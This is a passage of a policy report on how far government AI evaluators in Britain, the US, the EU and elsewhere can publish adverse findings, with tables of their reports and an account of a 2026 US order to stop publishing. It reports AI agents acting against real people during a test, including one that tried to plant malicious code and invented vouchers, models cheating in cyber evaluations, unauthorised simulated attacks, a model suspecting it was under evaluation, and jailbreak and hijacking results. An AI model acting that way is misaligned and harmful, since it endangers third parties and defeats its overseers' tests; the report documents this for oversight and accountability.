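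Commerce can amend its administrative order, and a president can revoke an executive order. Congress has given scientists one protection that is harder to remove. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 protects federal employees from retaliation if they report the censorship of research or technical information and reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or creates a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Suppressing a finding that an AI model can help with biological weapons might meet that test. The act does not require anyone to release the finding.

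### The European Union's AI Office and scientific panel

The European Union's AI Office has a dual mandate too, because it is part of the European Commission, which also invests in European AI and encourages companies to use it. Unlike the British and American evaluators, it has statutory powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate serious risks, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's powers to enforce these rules began in August 2026.

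Article 92 of the EU AI Act does not require the Commission to publish its evaluations, and Article 78 requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. A developer has less power to prevent a test in the EU than in Britain, but can still dispute how much of the result the public should see.

The act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission selects them, but they may not take instructions from anyone and must publish declarations of their interests. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk across the Union. The alert must include a contact at the developer, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

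Unlike an ordinary complaint, an alert allows the Commission to use its full powers of investigation under the act, once it has informed the European AI Board, which represents the member states. But Article 90 does not require the Commission to investigate or anyone to publish the alert. The panel can make it harder for the AI Office to ignore a danger, since outside experts will know that they raised it, but their duty of confidentiality limits what they can do if the office ignores it anyway.

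### Other governments' evaluators

Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the minister of science and ICT to operate an AI safety institute, whose work includes analysing risks and developing ways to evaluate safety. The act also promotes the AI industry, and the same ministry is responsible for both. The Korean example shows that a statute doesn't necessarily protect publication, because a legislature can establish an evaluator and leave every decision about its reports to the minister.

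Australia's institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources and is not a standalone regulator, ABC News (2026) reported. The department described the institute's first head, Kate Conroy, as its general manager for AI governance, so she leads a team as a departmental official and does not hold a separate office.

Some governments place part of the work outside the civil service. Singapore designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its institute. Canada funds some of its institute's research through CIFAR, a research charity, and India's institute works with universities. Academics who receive this funding usually expect to publish, and ministers would find it harder to stop them than their own officials. But these researchers are less likely to have seen an unreleased model, so they have fewer findings that a minister might want to withhold.

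France chose a network instead of a new organisation. Two offices jointly steer it. One coordinates national security for the prime minister, and the other supports French business. The first could object to an adverse finding on security grounds, and the second on economic grounds.

In the table, "not stated" means that the evaluator's founding texts do not make clear whether it can publish adverse findings. The entries for smaller institutes describe the arrangements that governments announced when setting up those institutes.

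| Evaluator | Parent body | Parent's promotional duties | Legal basis | Who appoints and dismisses the head | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Cabinet Office | AI strategy and the use of AI across government | Government policy | The government, under civil service rules | Not stated |
| US centre | NIST, part of the Commerce Department | Growth and exports of American industry | Departmental decision | Commerce Department | For research, NIST's head or a delegate; for official statements, public affairs officials |
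| EU AI Office | European Commission | Investment in European AI and its wider use | AI Act and a Commission decision | European Commission | Not stated for model evaluations |
| South Korea | A state research institute under the Ministry of Science and ICT | Growth of the AI industry | AI Basic Act | Not stated | Not stated |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency, under the economy ministry | Spread of information technology | Government decision | Not stated | Not stated |
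| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Growth of Canadian industry | Government decision | Not stated | Not stated |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University, with government funding | The main government funder develops the digital industry | Government designation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Growth of Australian industry | Government decision | The department | Not stated |
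| India | IndiaAI Mission, under the IT ministry | Computing power and money for AI firms | Government programme | Not stated | Not stated |
| France | Two government offices, one for security and one for business | Support for French firms | Government decision, with no separate legal body | Not stated | Not stated |

The last column matters most for publication independence, and it is nearly empty. An empty cell usually means the evaluator can't decide for itself whether to publish, because an official without written authority to publish has to ask a superior.

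### The company agreements

DSIT signed public memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July 2025 and Google DeepMind in December 2025. Each combines safety work with economic aims. For example, the government and the company agree to explore uses of AI in public services or science, and the company agrees to continue or deepen its work with the institute. The memoranda are statements of intent and are not legally binding on either side.

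The agreements contain no procedure for an adverse finding. They do not give the company a fixed number of days to comment on a draft, set a date after which the institute may publish, or provide for a referee to settle disagreements. Because the agreements combine several subjects, officials who hear a company's complaint about a finding may also be negotiating with it about data centres or public services.

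The AI Security Institute has a separate research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Under it, the company shares proprietary models and data with the institute's researchers, and the two publish joint reports. Joint work gives the institute access it could not otherwise get. But a joint paper normally needs the consent of all its authors, which gives the company a veto it would not have over the institute's own report.

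The working agreements for individual tests probably contain the terms that would settle a dispute, but the government has not published them. They presumably cover who may see the model, how the institute must store what it learns, and whether the company can review a draft. Outsiders cannot tell whether "review" means correcting factual errors, removing trade secrets or refusing consent to publication.

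The American agreements are similar. In August 2024 NIST announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the US centre access to major new models before and after their release. The centre planned to work with the UK institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies. The announcement described a private exchange of advice and included no commitment to publish the results.

Federal law supplies some of the missing confidentiality rules. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. Officials face no comparable penalty for withholding too much, so a cautious employee who is unsure whether a sentence reveals a secret will cut it.

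Other rules apply if the agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. NIST used this form for its AI safety consortium in 2024. The law prohibits the laboratory from disclosing a partner's confidential commercial information, and it allows the laboratory's director to withhold some results of the joint work if they would have been confidential had they come from the partner. The director can withhold them for up to five years, which is far longer than most AI models stay in use. A list of attacks that defeat a model's safeguards could be withheld this way even if government scientists discovered all of them.

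### What a company can do about a result it dislikes

A company in Britain can dispute the method or ask for cuts. If it has given information in confidence, it can also ask a court to prevent the department from disclosing it. A department's lawyers might advise delay in response to a threat of legal action alone.

Outside the European Union, the developer's strongest response to an adverse report is to refuse to provide its next model, or to provide it so late that the testers have only a few days. This requires no legal action, and the developer need not connect it to the report. Because the evaluator knows this in advance, it may hold back findings without the company ever making a threat.

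A company that withdrew from testing after a bad report might look as though it had something to hide, and would lose the evaluator's advice on attacks. A government could also respond by making testing compulsory. Withdrawing harms the company most when the public knows that it used to take part and has stopped, which is another reason why a register of tests would strengthen the evaluator's position.

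A developer can't threaten to refuse evaluators access to a model whose weights are open. The agreements therefore tend to protect developers of closed models, including the largest American ones, from criticism, but not developers that release their weights.

### What the texts cannot show about practice

The UK's AI Security Institute published its warning of 29 November 2026 even though formal rules gave it no right to do so. It posted the letter on its own website, under the names of its directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, on the same day the Prime Minister's Office released it. They wrote that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

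The letter is good evidence that the institute can criticise the state of AI safety in public, but weaker evidence that it could embarrass the prime minister, because Burnham was calling for a G20 agreement on AI in 2027 and a frightening letter from his own scientists supported his case. Publishing a letter that named a British government system as unsafe would have been stronger evidence of that.

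The Commerce Department's rules explicitly protected research, but the US government still ordered its centre to stop publishing in 2026. A written rule helps only if somebody is willing to invoke it against a superior and the work falls within its terms.

The British documents also do not address the possibility that another government might intervene between a developer and the institute, as the White House reportedly did in September 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access resumed after 17 days. The Cabinet Office attributed the new round of tests to work with developers and the US government. The institute regained access by negotiating, and could not have gone to court for it.

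The texts also cannot show how often anyone has used them to stop a report. A rule against refusing publication on policy grounds may go unused for years because managers never try to refuse anything, or because scientists have stopped submitting papers they expect their managers to dislike.

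## What the evaluators have published, and about whom

The US centre has published eight reports on particular AI models since 2024. The first two covered American models, and the next six covered Chinese ones. The UK institute publishes more. In 2026 it released damaging results about named products from OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have signed agreements with British ministers. Neither evaluator's list of publications includes a finding against its own government's use of AI or its plans for growth.

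### Eight American reports

The table combines NIST's news list with its separate report pages. Every report names the model and its developer. A jailbreak is a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards.

| Published | Model | Country | Weights | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the UK institute) | US | Closed | Known jailbreaks got past most of the safeguards tested |
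| 18 December 2024 | OpenAI o1 (with the UK institute) | US | Closed | Much like earlier models, but better at some code-breaking tasks |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Open | Behind American models on performance, cost and security |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Open | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind American ones and heavily censored in Chinese |
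| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Open | About eight months behind the best American models, but cheap to run |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | China | Open | Probably the most capable open model at its release, with mixed safeguards |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | China | Open from late July | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks, and willing to attempt them |
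| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | China | Open | The most capable open model at cyberattacks |

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations and published five reports, which covered seven models. If each evaluation covered one model, the reports covered about one in six evaluations.

Chance is unlikely to explain the run of Chinese models. If half of the centre's evaluations concerned American models and officials picked six results to publish without regard to country, all six would concern Chinese models about once in 64 tries. The American share is probably higher than half, since the centre's known testing agreements are with American companies, and a higher share would make that outcome even less likely.

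That still doesn't show that anyone suppressed a report. The Chinese models all had open weights or were about to, so the centre could test them without the developers' permission and owed the developers no confidentiality. OpenAI's gpt-oss helps to test this explanation, because it is an American model with open weights. CAISI (the US centre's name at the time) included scores for gpt-oss as a comparison in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, but never published a separate report on gpt-oss. So open weights don't seem to be the whole explanation, though this is only one model, and it was less capable than the best closed models of its day.

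The centre's instructions explain more of the pattern in the table. In *America's AI Action Plan*, issued in July 2025, the White House told the centre to work with American developers on evaluating their models for national security risks. For Chinese models, it told the centre to publish evaluations, where appropriate, of censorship and of agreement with Communist Party positions. Officials could have produced the pattern by following the plan, without anyone blocking a report on an American model.

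The DeepSeek report was also useful to the evaluators' parent department. When it came out in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

### Are the reports on Chinese models fair?

A report can suit a department and still be accurate. According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put the gap at eight months after running a set of tests, some of which DeepSeek could not have seen. The centre had committed to the set in advance, so it could not pick only the tests on which DeepSeek did badly.

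The centre has also published results favourable to Chinese developers, which suggests it does not want only bad news about China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of the publicly available attacks hijacked the model, meaning made it follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in its emails or documents. The centre judged the model probably harder to hijack than other open models.

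The American centre found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The UK's AISI reached the same conclusion on short tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, but found that GLM-5.2 did worse on long ones, matching a model nearly seven months older. The UK results offer a further check because the two evaluators used different tests, though they work closely together.

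The choice of comparison can still affect how a sound result looks. The American report on V4 Pro compared its running costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini and found that the Chinese model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the test. The British testers compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which was about as capable on short cyber tasks, and found that V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Neither comparison is wrong. The American testers had excluded any American model that cost much more per token (the unit of text by which developers charge), and someone shopping for a cheap model might do the same. But that rule also excluded the models that would make DeepSeek look cheapest.

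### The joint report on Kimi K3

In July 2026 the British and American evaluators published their first joint report on a model since 2024. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, in time to warn people before anyone could download the model.

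The evaluators ran Kimi K3 through a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The evaluators acknowledge that the network had no active defenders and that Kimi K3's overall score came from a single set of 41 tasks.

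The evaluators reported on Kimi K3 a week after its release. The US centre took 36 days for Kimi K2 Thinking, 31 for GLM-5.2 and 34 for GLM-5.3. If a report on a dangerous ability can come out that quickly, a security review alone is a poor explanation for many months of silence. Reports on American models might reasonably take longer, because a reviewer also has to remove the developers' trade secrets.

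The text of the joint report does not name the American models that did better than Kimi K3. In its own post on GLM-5.2 the same month, the UK institute named Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the models behind some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen.

### What the US centre has published about American models

The harshest American report on an American model came out in November 2024, four weeks after Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. British and American evaluators had tested the model before its release, and the American team found that publicly known jailbreaks defeated most of the safeguards it tested. The evaluators added that other models had shown similar weaknesses, which was true and softened the finding for Anthropic.

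In January 2025 the centre's staff published a research post about hijacking AI agents. Their new attacks took over an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 81% of attempts, compared with 11% for the strongest earlier attack. They included this adverse result to illustrate a testing method, so a count of only official model assessments would miss it.

After the centre was renamed in June 2025, flaws in American products became public together with news of their repair. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that the centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said both evaluators had similarly helped it strengthen its safeguards. These cases support the argument that an evaluator close to government can get faults repaired,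 but they don't show that it could have published the faults if the companies had refused to act.

The centre's reports on Chinese models also cover American ones, so it has published more about American models than a count of its reports suggests. The graph of overall ability in the V4 Pro report drew on 35 models. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for turning known software flaws into working attacks: 57 for Mythos Preview, 41 for GPT-5.5, 38 for Opus 4.8 and 21 for GLM-5.2.

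The centre disclosed the figure of 57 accurately. It would be a warning about a dangerous product in a report on Mythos Preview, but in a report on GLM-5.2 it is evidence of an American lead, and few readers would come away worried about Anthropic.

### The British record

The UK institute's blog mixes model results with research, software and news of partnerships. This table covers its main reports on the behaviour or abilities of particular models, including the two December reports that followed its letter to the prime minister.

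| Published | Models | Named? | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five publicly available models | No, code names only | Basic jailbreaks defeated the safeguards |
| November and December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI o1 | Yes | Joint reports with the US centre |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Yes | Tests for behaviour that conflicts with users' intentions |
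| December 2025 | Two years of tests | Headline results pooled | Weaknesses in the safeguards of every system tested |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Yes | Much better at long simulated cyberattacks |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Yes | The second model to complete one of the simulated attacks |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Yes | Four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks |
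| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Yes | Joint report with the US centre |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Unauthorised actions against real people during a test |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | More unauthorised attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | Broke into the hardest simulated network in every completed run |
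| December 2026 | Frontier models, including Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Models are becoming harder to monitor |

The institute has become much readier to name models. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), its chair wrote only that "these models" had weak safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) pooled its results, which were also hard to use against any one company. The institute reported that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested and that the strength of safeguards varied between models, but it did not tell customers which models were worse.

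Many of the named reports from 2026 measure how well models carry out cyberattacks. A developer may not mind a high score, since it warns the public but also advertises the model. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest test network. The result is alarming, but the institute said it supported the "Critical" cyber risk rating that OpenAI had already given both models.

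The September report on GPT-6 Astra is more critical of OpenAI. The institute found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. No company benefits from a reputation for such products. The institute could probably have kept the result private, because the attacks were simulated and had no victims to complain. Ministers had signed a memorandum with OpenAI that included economic aims, so the report would be hard to explain if strategic silence were the rule in Britain.

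The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December, also reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in such tests less reassuring, which is awkward for Anthropic and exposes a weakness in the institute's own methods.

Research papers supply some of the missing information on safeguards. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way of producing jailbreaks that worked against the best-defended systems, including those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

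Up to late October 2026, the institute's blog listed no report devoted to a Google model, and none of its titles or summaries named one, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and a research agreement with the institute. Reports covering several models may well include Google's, and the institute may have concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic because their models were the strongest at cyberattacks. The absence is still notable because Google DeepMind is the leading developer that a British minister would have most reason to protect.

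### An accident in the institute's own tests

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Researchers had set AI agents a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

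The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, according to Cyber Daily. It admitted that nobody was monitoring the tests live, that faulty instructions made some tasks look impossible, and that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. It also said it intended to have METR, an outside evaluator, carry out an independent review. A written ministerial statement to the Commons, HCWS314, followed on 7 September.

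This is the clearest case of a government evaluator publishing an adverse finding about itself. It is weaker evidence that the institute was free to choose whether to publish, because the incident probably couldn't have been kept secret for long. The agents had acted on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, and a maintainer had already challenged one of them there. The institute also had to warn GitHub and the people affected. The institute admitted its own mistakes, which makes it hard to believe that this was a stunt to show off the developers' new tools, as some commentators suspected, according to the legal news service Out-Law. In October, when it was under less pressure to explain itself, the institute published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved that way.

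AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute in September, a month after the incident report. The reported White House request to both Anthropic and OpenAI is a better explanation than retaliation, because OpenAI had played only a small part in the incident. The institute still criticised both companies' models in September and October, despite the loss of access.

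### The letter to the prime minister

The letter of 29 November 2026 was about the direction of the whole field. According to The Straits Times, its authors wrote that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

They also said that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. The institute had already reported in May that the doubling was speeding up, so this part of the warning was public before the letter.

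The institute's directors had given Prime Minister Burnham frank advice, but it was he who decided to publish the letter. The Prime Minister's Office stated in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he had asked the institute to publish it that afternoon. He read the letter's main conclusion to a committee of MPs the same day and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

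### Findings about the government's own AI

Up to late October 2026, no title or summary on the institute's blog criticised a department's use of AI or the government's growth policy. The closest items criticise the institute itself. In April 2026, it reported that an AI agent in a supposedly sealed test environment had worked out the institute's name and identified one of its staff. In July, it described using AI models to look for faults in the set-up of its research platform. On the economy, it worked with the government's Future of Work Unit to study how much AI raises workers' productivity, a subject that suits a government promoting AI.

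The institute may never have examined a government chatbot or a plan for data centres. Other bodies do that work, such as the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament and has examined how departments use AI. The lack of criticism is therefore weak evidence of suppression. But it also means nobody has seen how ministers would respond to a finding that a system they had bought was unsafe.

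The US centre is closer to such a case. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI for USAi, a service for federal agencies. NIST's list announces the agreement but includes no results from it. A serious fault found in a model already on federal computers would embarrass both agencies, and neither promised in the announcement to publish such a finding.

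### Results that developers release

Some government findings reach the public only through a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it has undergone. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI wrote that the UK institute had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals, and one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI added that it was patching that one, and that anyone developing such an attack would probably have lost their account before succeeding.

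The institute's blog has no separate report on that test. The public learned of a serious adverse finding about a named product when the product launched, which is earlier than most government reports would have come out. But OpenAI chose the wording, placed the finding among its own reassurances and could have left it out. Outsiders can't compare the card with what the institute told the company.

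Developers have more reason to include such a finding if they have fixed the fault or expect the evaluator to publish it anyway. A card is therefore useful alongside an evaluator's own report, but is a poor substitute for it. The evaluator also benefits, because a bad result can become public without the evaluator taking responsibility for embarrassing the company.

### Other countries' evaluators

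Japan's institute has published a comparable report, also on a Chinese model. Its assessment of GLM-5.3, released on 30 October 2026, found that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

The American centre had assessed the same model six weeks earlier, and so had Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer. Anthropic's researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude. They cited the American centre's assessment alongside their own. A government report on a Chinese model can therefore be accurate and useful to defenders, and also help an American company's sales.

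In July 2025 the international network of AI institutes also published a joint testing exercise on AI agents, covering fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The exercise aimed to improve testing methods rather than judge particular products. Countries with different commercial interests can agree on testing methods more easily than on whose model is unsafe.

### The missing half of the record

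No government lists the tests it has kept private, but a few have been revealed by accident. The institute's July 2026 post on open models compared its new results with "internal evaluations" from 2025, which had put open models six to ten months behind closed ones. The institute had not published those 2025 results. It cannot have been protecting a developer's secrets, because anyone could download the models, but it may have lacked the time to write the results up.

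In 2024 the institute's chair wrote that it had tested one frontier model before release, as the chancellor had announced in the Budget, and promised to share more "in due course". He did not name the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether any later report fulfilled the promise.

Claude Fable is a more recent example. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before their release and that this had helped to identify risks, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute published a report on Mythos Preview, but as of late October its blog had no report with Fable in the title or summary. The results may have gone to Anthropic, into a system card or into a later study of several models. The institute may also have found nothing worth a report, or officials may have held back something embarrassing.

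## The 2026 order to the US evaluator to stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told the US centre to stop publishing reports on the AI models it tested. Over the next 100 days the centre published three assessments of Chinese models, one of them with the UK institute. It published none devoted to an American model, but it hadn't published one since 2024. The evidence therefore points to a selective restriction, which may have had less effect on what the public could read than the headlines implied.

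| Date in 2026 | Event | Confirmed by documents or on the record | Known only from unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Collin Burns loses the director's post | The Commerce Department chose Chris Fall instead | The White House forced Burns out after four days |
| 11 May | An announcement of company agreements disappears | Reuters found the page missing | Nothing |
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | The full text | Who won and lost inside the administration |
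| 9 June | The Journal reports the instruction to stop | A general White House statement about AI policy | The instruction, its scope and its purpose |
| 20 July | Fall resigns | The resignation | That the job was always temporary |
| August to early November | The government keeps its testing framework secret | Redacted records and a letter refusing others | Nothing |
| 8 November | The Associated Press reports an informal line to the White House | Nothing | The whole arrangement |

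### A lost appointment and a missing page

Burns had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic before the Commerce Department picked him to direct the centre. Within days the department gave the job to Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quoted the department's announcement of Fall, so the change is certain, but the circumstances are less clear. Axios wrote that Burns was "reportedly pushed out after just four days on the job", while Mitchell's sources said the department was still completing Burns's hiring.

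Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* blamed the White House, and in part its dislike of Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. Fall took over knowing how quickly a director could lose the post, although none of this directly concerned publication.

On 5 May the department announced the centre's testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Six days later the announcement had been removed from the government website. *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the old address showed an error message and later redirected to the centre's home page. The department and the White House did not immediately answer questions about the removal.

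The missing text, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, contained no obvious secrets. It explained that developers often give the centre models with weakened safeguards and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. It listed the agreements' purposes as sharing information, improving products voluntarily, and giving the government a clear picture of AI capabilities, but did not include informing the public.

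The disappearance could have been a web editor's mistake, but on the day Reuters noticed it, the Washington Post reported that the administration was split over who should evaluate AI models. The Post's *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* quoted one person who called the dispute a "knife fight" between Commerce officials and national security aides. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Commerce was resisting a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles codebreaking and hacking, was already testing Anthropic's Mythos. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both the intelligence agencies and Commerce to have a role. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identified a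 third faction of aides friendly to the industry.

### What Executive Order 14409 changed

Trump signed the order on 2 June, settling much of the dispute in favour of the security agencies. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the War Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process to test how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then volunteer such a model for government testing for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners.

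The three departments had to consult Commerce, through the director of NIST, when they designed this process. The order does not list Commerce among those the NSA's director must consult about a particular model, and it does not mention the centre. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also described Commerce's role in the classified testing as consultative.

Two provisions of the order make publication less likely, though the order does not ban it. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order makes no provision for sharing them with the public. The government also receives covered models subject to "nondisclosure requirements", which the order does not define. A developer might use these requirements to insist that officials keep an adverse finding private, a protection that Chinese developers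 of open models would not have.

The centre had no duty to publish before the order either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not specify which organisations should do the technical work of benchmarking, so the centre could still have done some of it.

### The reported instruction

The Journal's story appeared a week after the order. According to Gizmodo's summary, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government implemented the order, but the centre would keep testing models and sharing its results with other agencies. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who works for the White House and has no formal authority over the centre.

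The Journal's sources linked the pause to fears that advanced models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There is a reasonable case for a pause on those grounds. Attackers can use a public ranking of models by their skill at breaking into software to decide which one to try to obtain. Detailed results could also reveal what the classified tests measure, and officials might want to agree on what to classify before anyone published more.

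The administration has not made that case in public. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". The reported pause had no public end date. If it was meant to last until the agencies had designed the new process, it should have ended around 1 August, the order's deadline.

A favourable finding about an American company became public while the pause was supposedly in force. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models over their hacking abilities, and lifted them about two weeks later. Transformer reported that the centre seems to have tested the model involved a few days before Anthropic took it offline, but that the results had little influence on what happened. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, Anthropic then announced that the centre's researchers had tested its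 old and new safeguards "and agree that they are extraordinarily strong".

Anthropic may have described the results accurately, but outsiders had to rely on the word of the company that benefited from them. Adverse results from the centre did not come out this way. Transformer reported that the documents accompanying Mythos, Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 listed several weaknesses that the UK institute had found but none that the US centre had found. The centre may have found no weaknesses, or the companies may have left them out.

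### A resignation and two letters from Congress

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected first. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, he asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, which Sen. Budd's office (2026) released, he supported the order's security aims and praised the NSA's expertise. But he argued that open results help other researchers and companies test models themselves. He also credited the centre with showing the public that Chinese models lagged behind American ones and that DeepSeek's models had security flaws.

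Budd read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The text leaves that decision to the agencies running the process, while the director decides which models the process covers. Under either reading, the centre doesn't decide when assessments are shared.

Fall resigned on 20 July, after about three months in the post. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios' *Scoop*, and an unnamed official there said his appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of the centre. None of the news reports links Fall's departure to the dispute over publication, but it removed one person who might have argued for releasing a report. It also left Raman in charge of both the centre, which writes the reports, and NIST, which can refuse to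 release them.

On 13 August Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Khanna is his party's senior member on the House committee that studies competition with China. In the letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) posted, he asked Lutnick to justify the removal of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the agreements page and the block on model reports. (One question treats Fall as ousted, although the letter's opening describes a resignation, as Commerce does.)

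Khanna's main complaint was the narrower one that CAISI had stopped reporting how far Chinese models spread propaganda and censor their answers, although the White House had told it to study this and publish where appropriate. CAISI's own reports support him. In December 2025 it measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages, but its July assessment of GLM-5.2 has sections on general ability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, and none on censorship. The joint report on Kimi K3 covers only cyberattacks.

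An official may have forbidden the subject, or the centre may have dropped it to save time. The joint report came out a week after Kimi K3's release, and the administration was preoccupied with hacking by then. The motive may also have been diplomatic, since Trump had gone to China in May expecting to discuss AI with Xi Jinping, but none of these sources reports such a motive.

The two letters show that members of both parties support publication, though for limited reasons. Budd and Khanna both valued reports that exposed faults in Chinese models, but neither asked specifically for critical reports on American ones.

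### The secret testing framework

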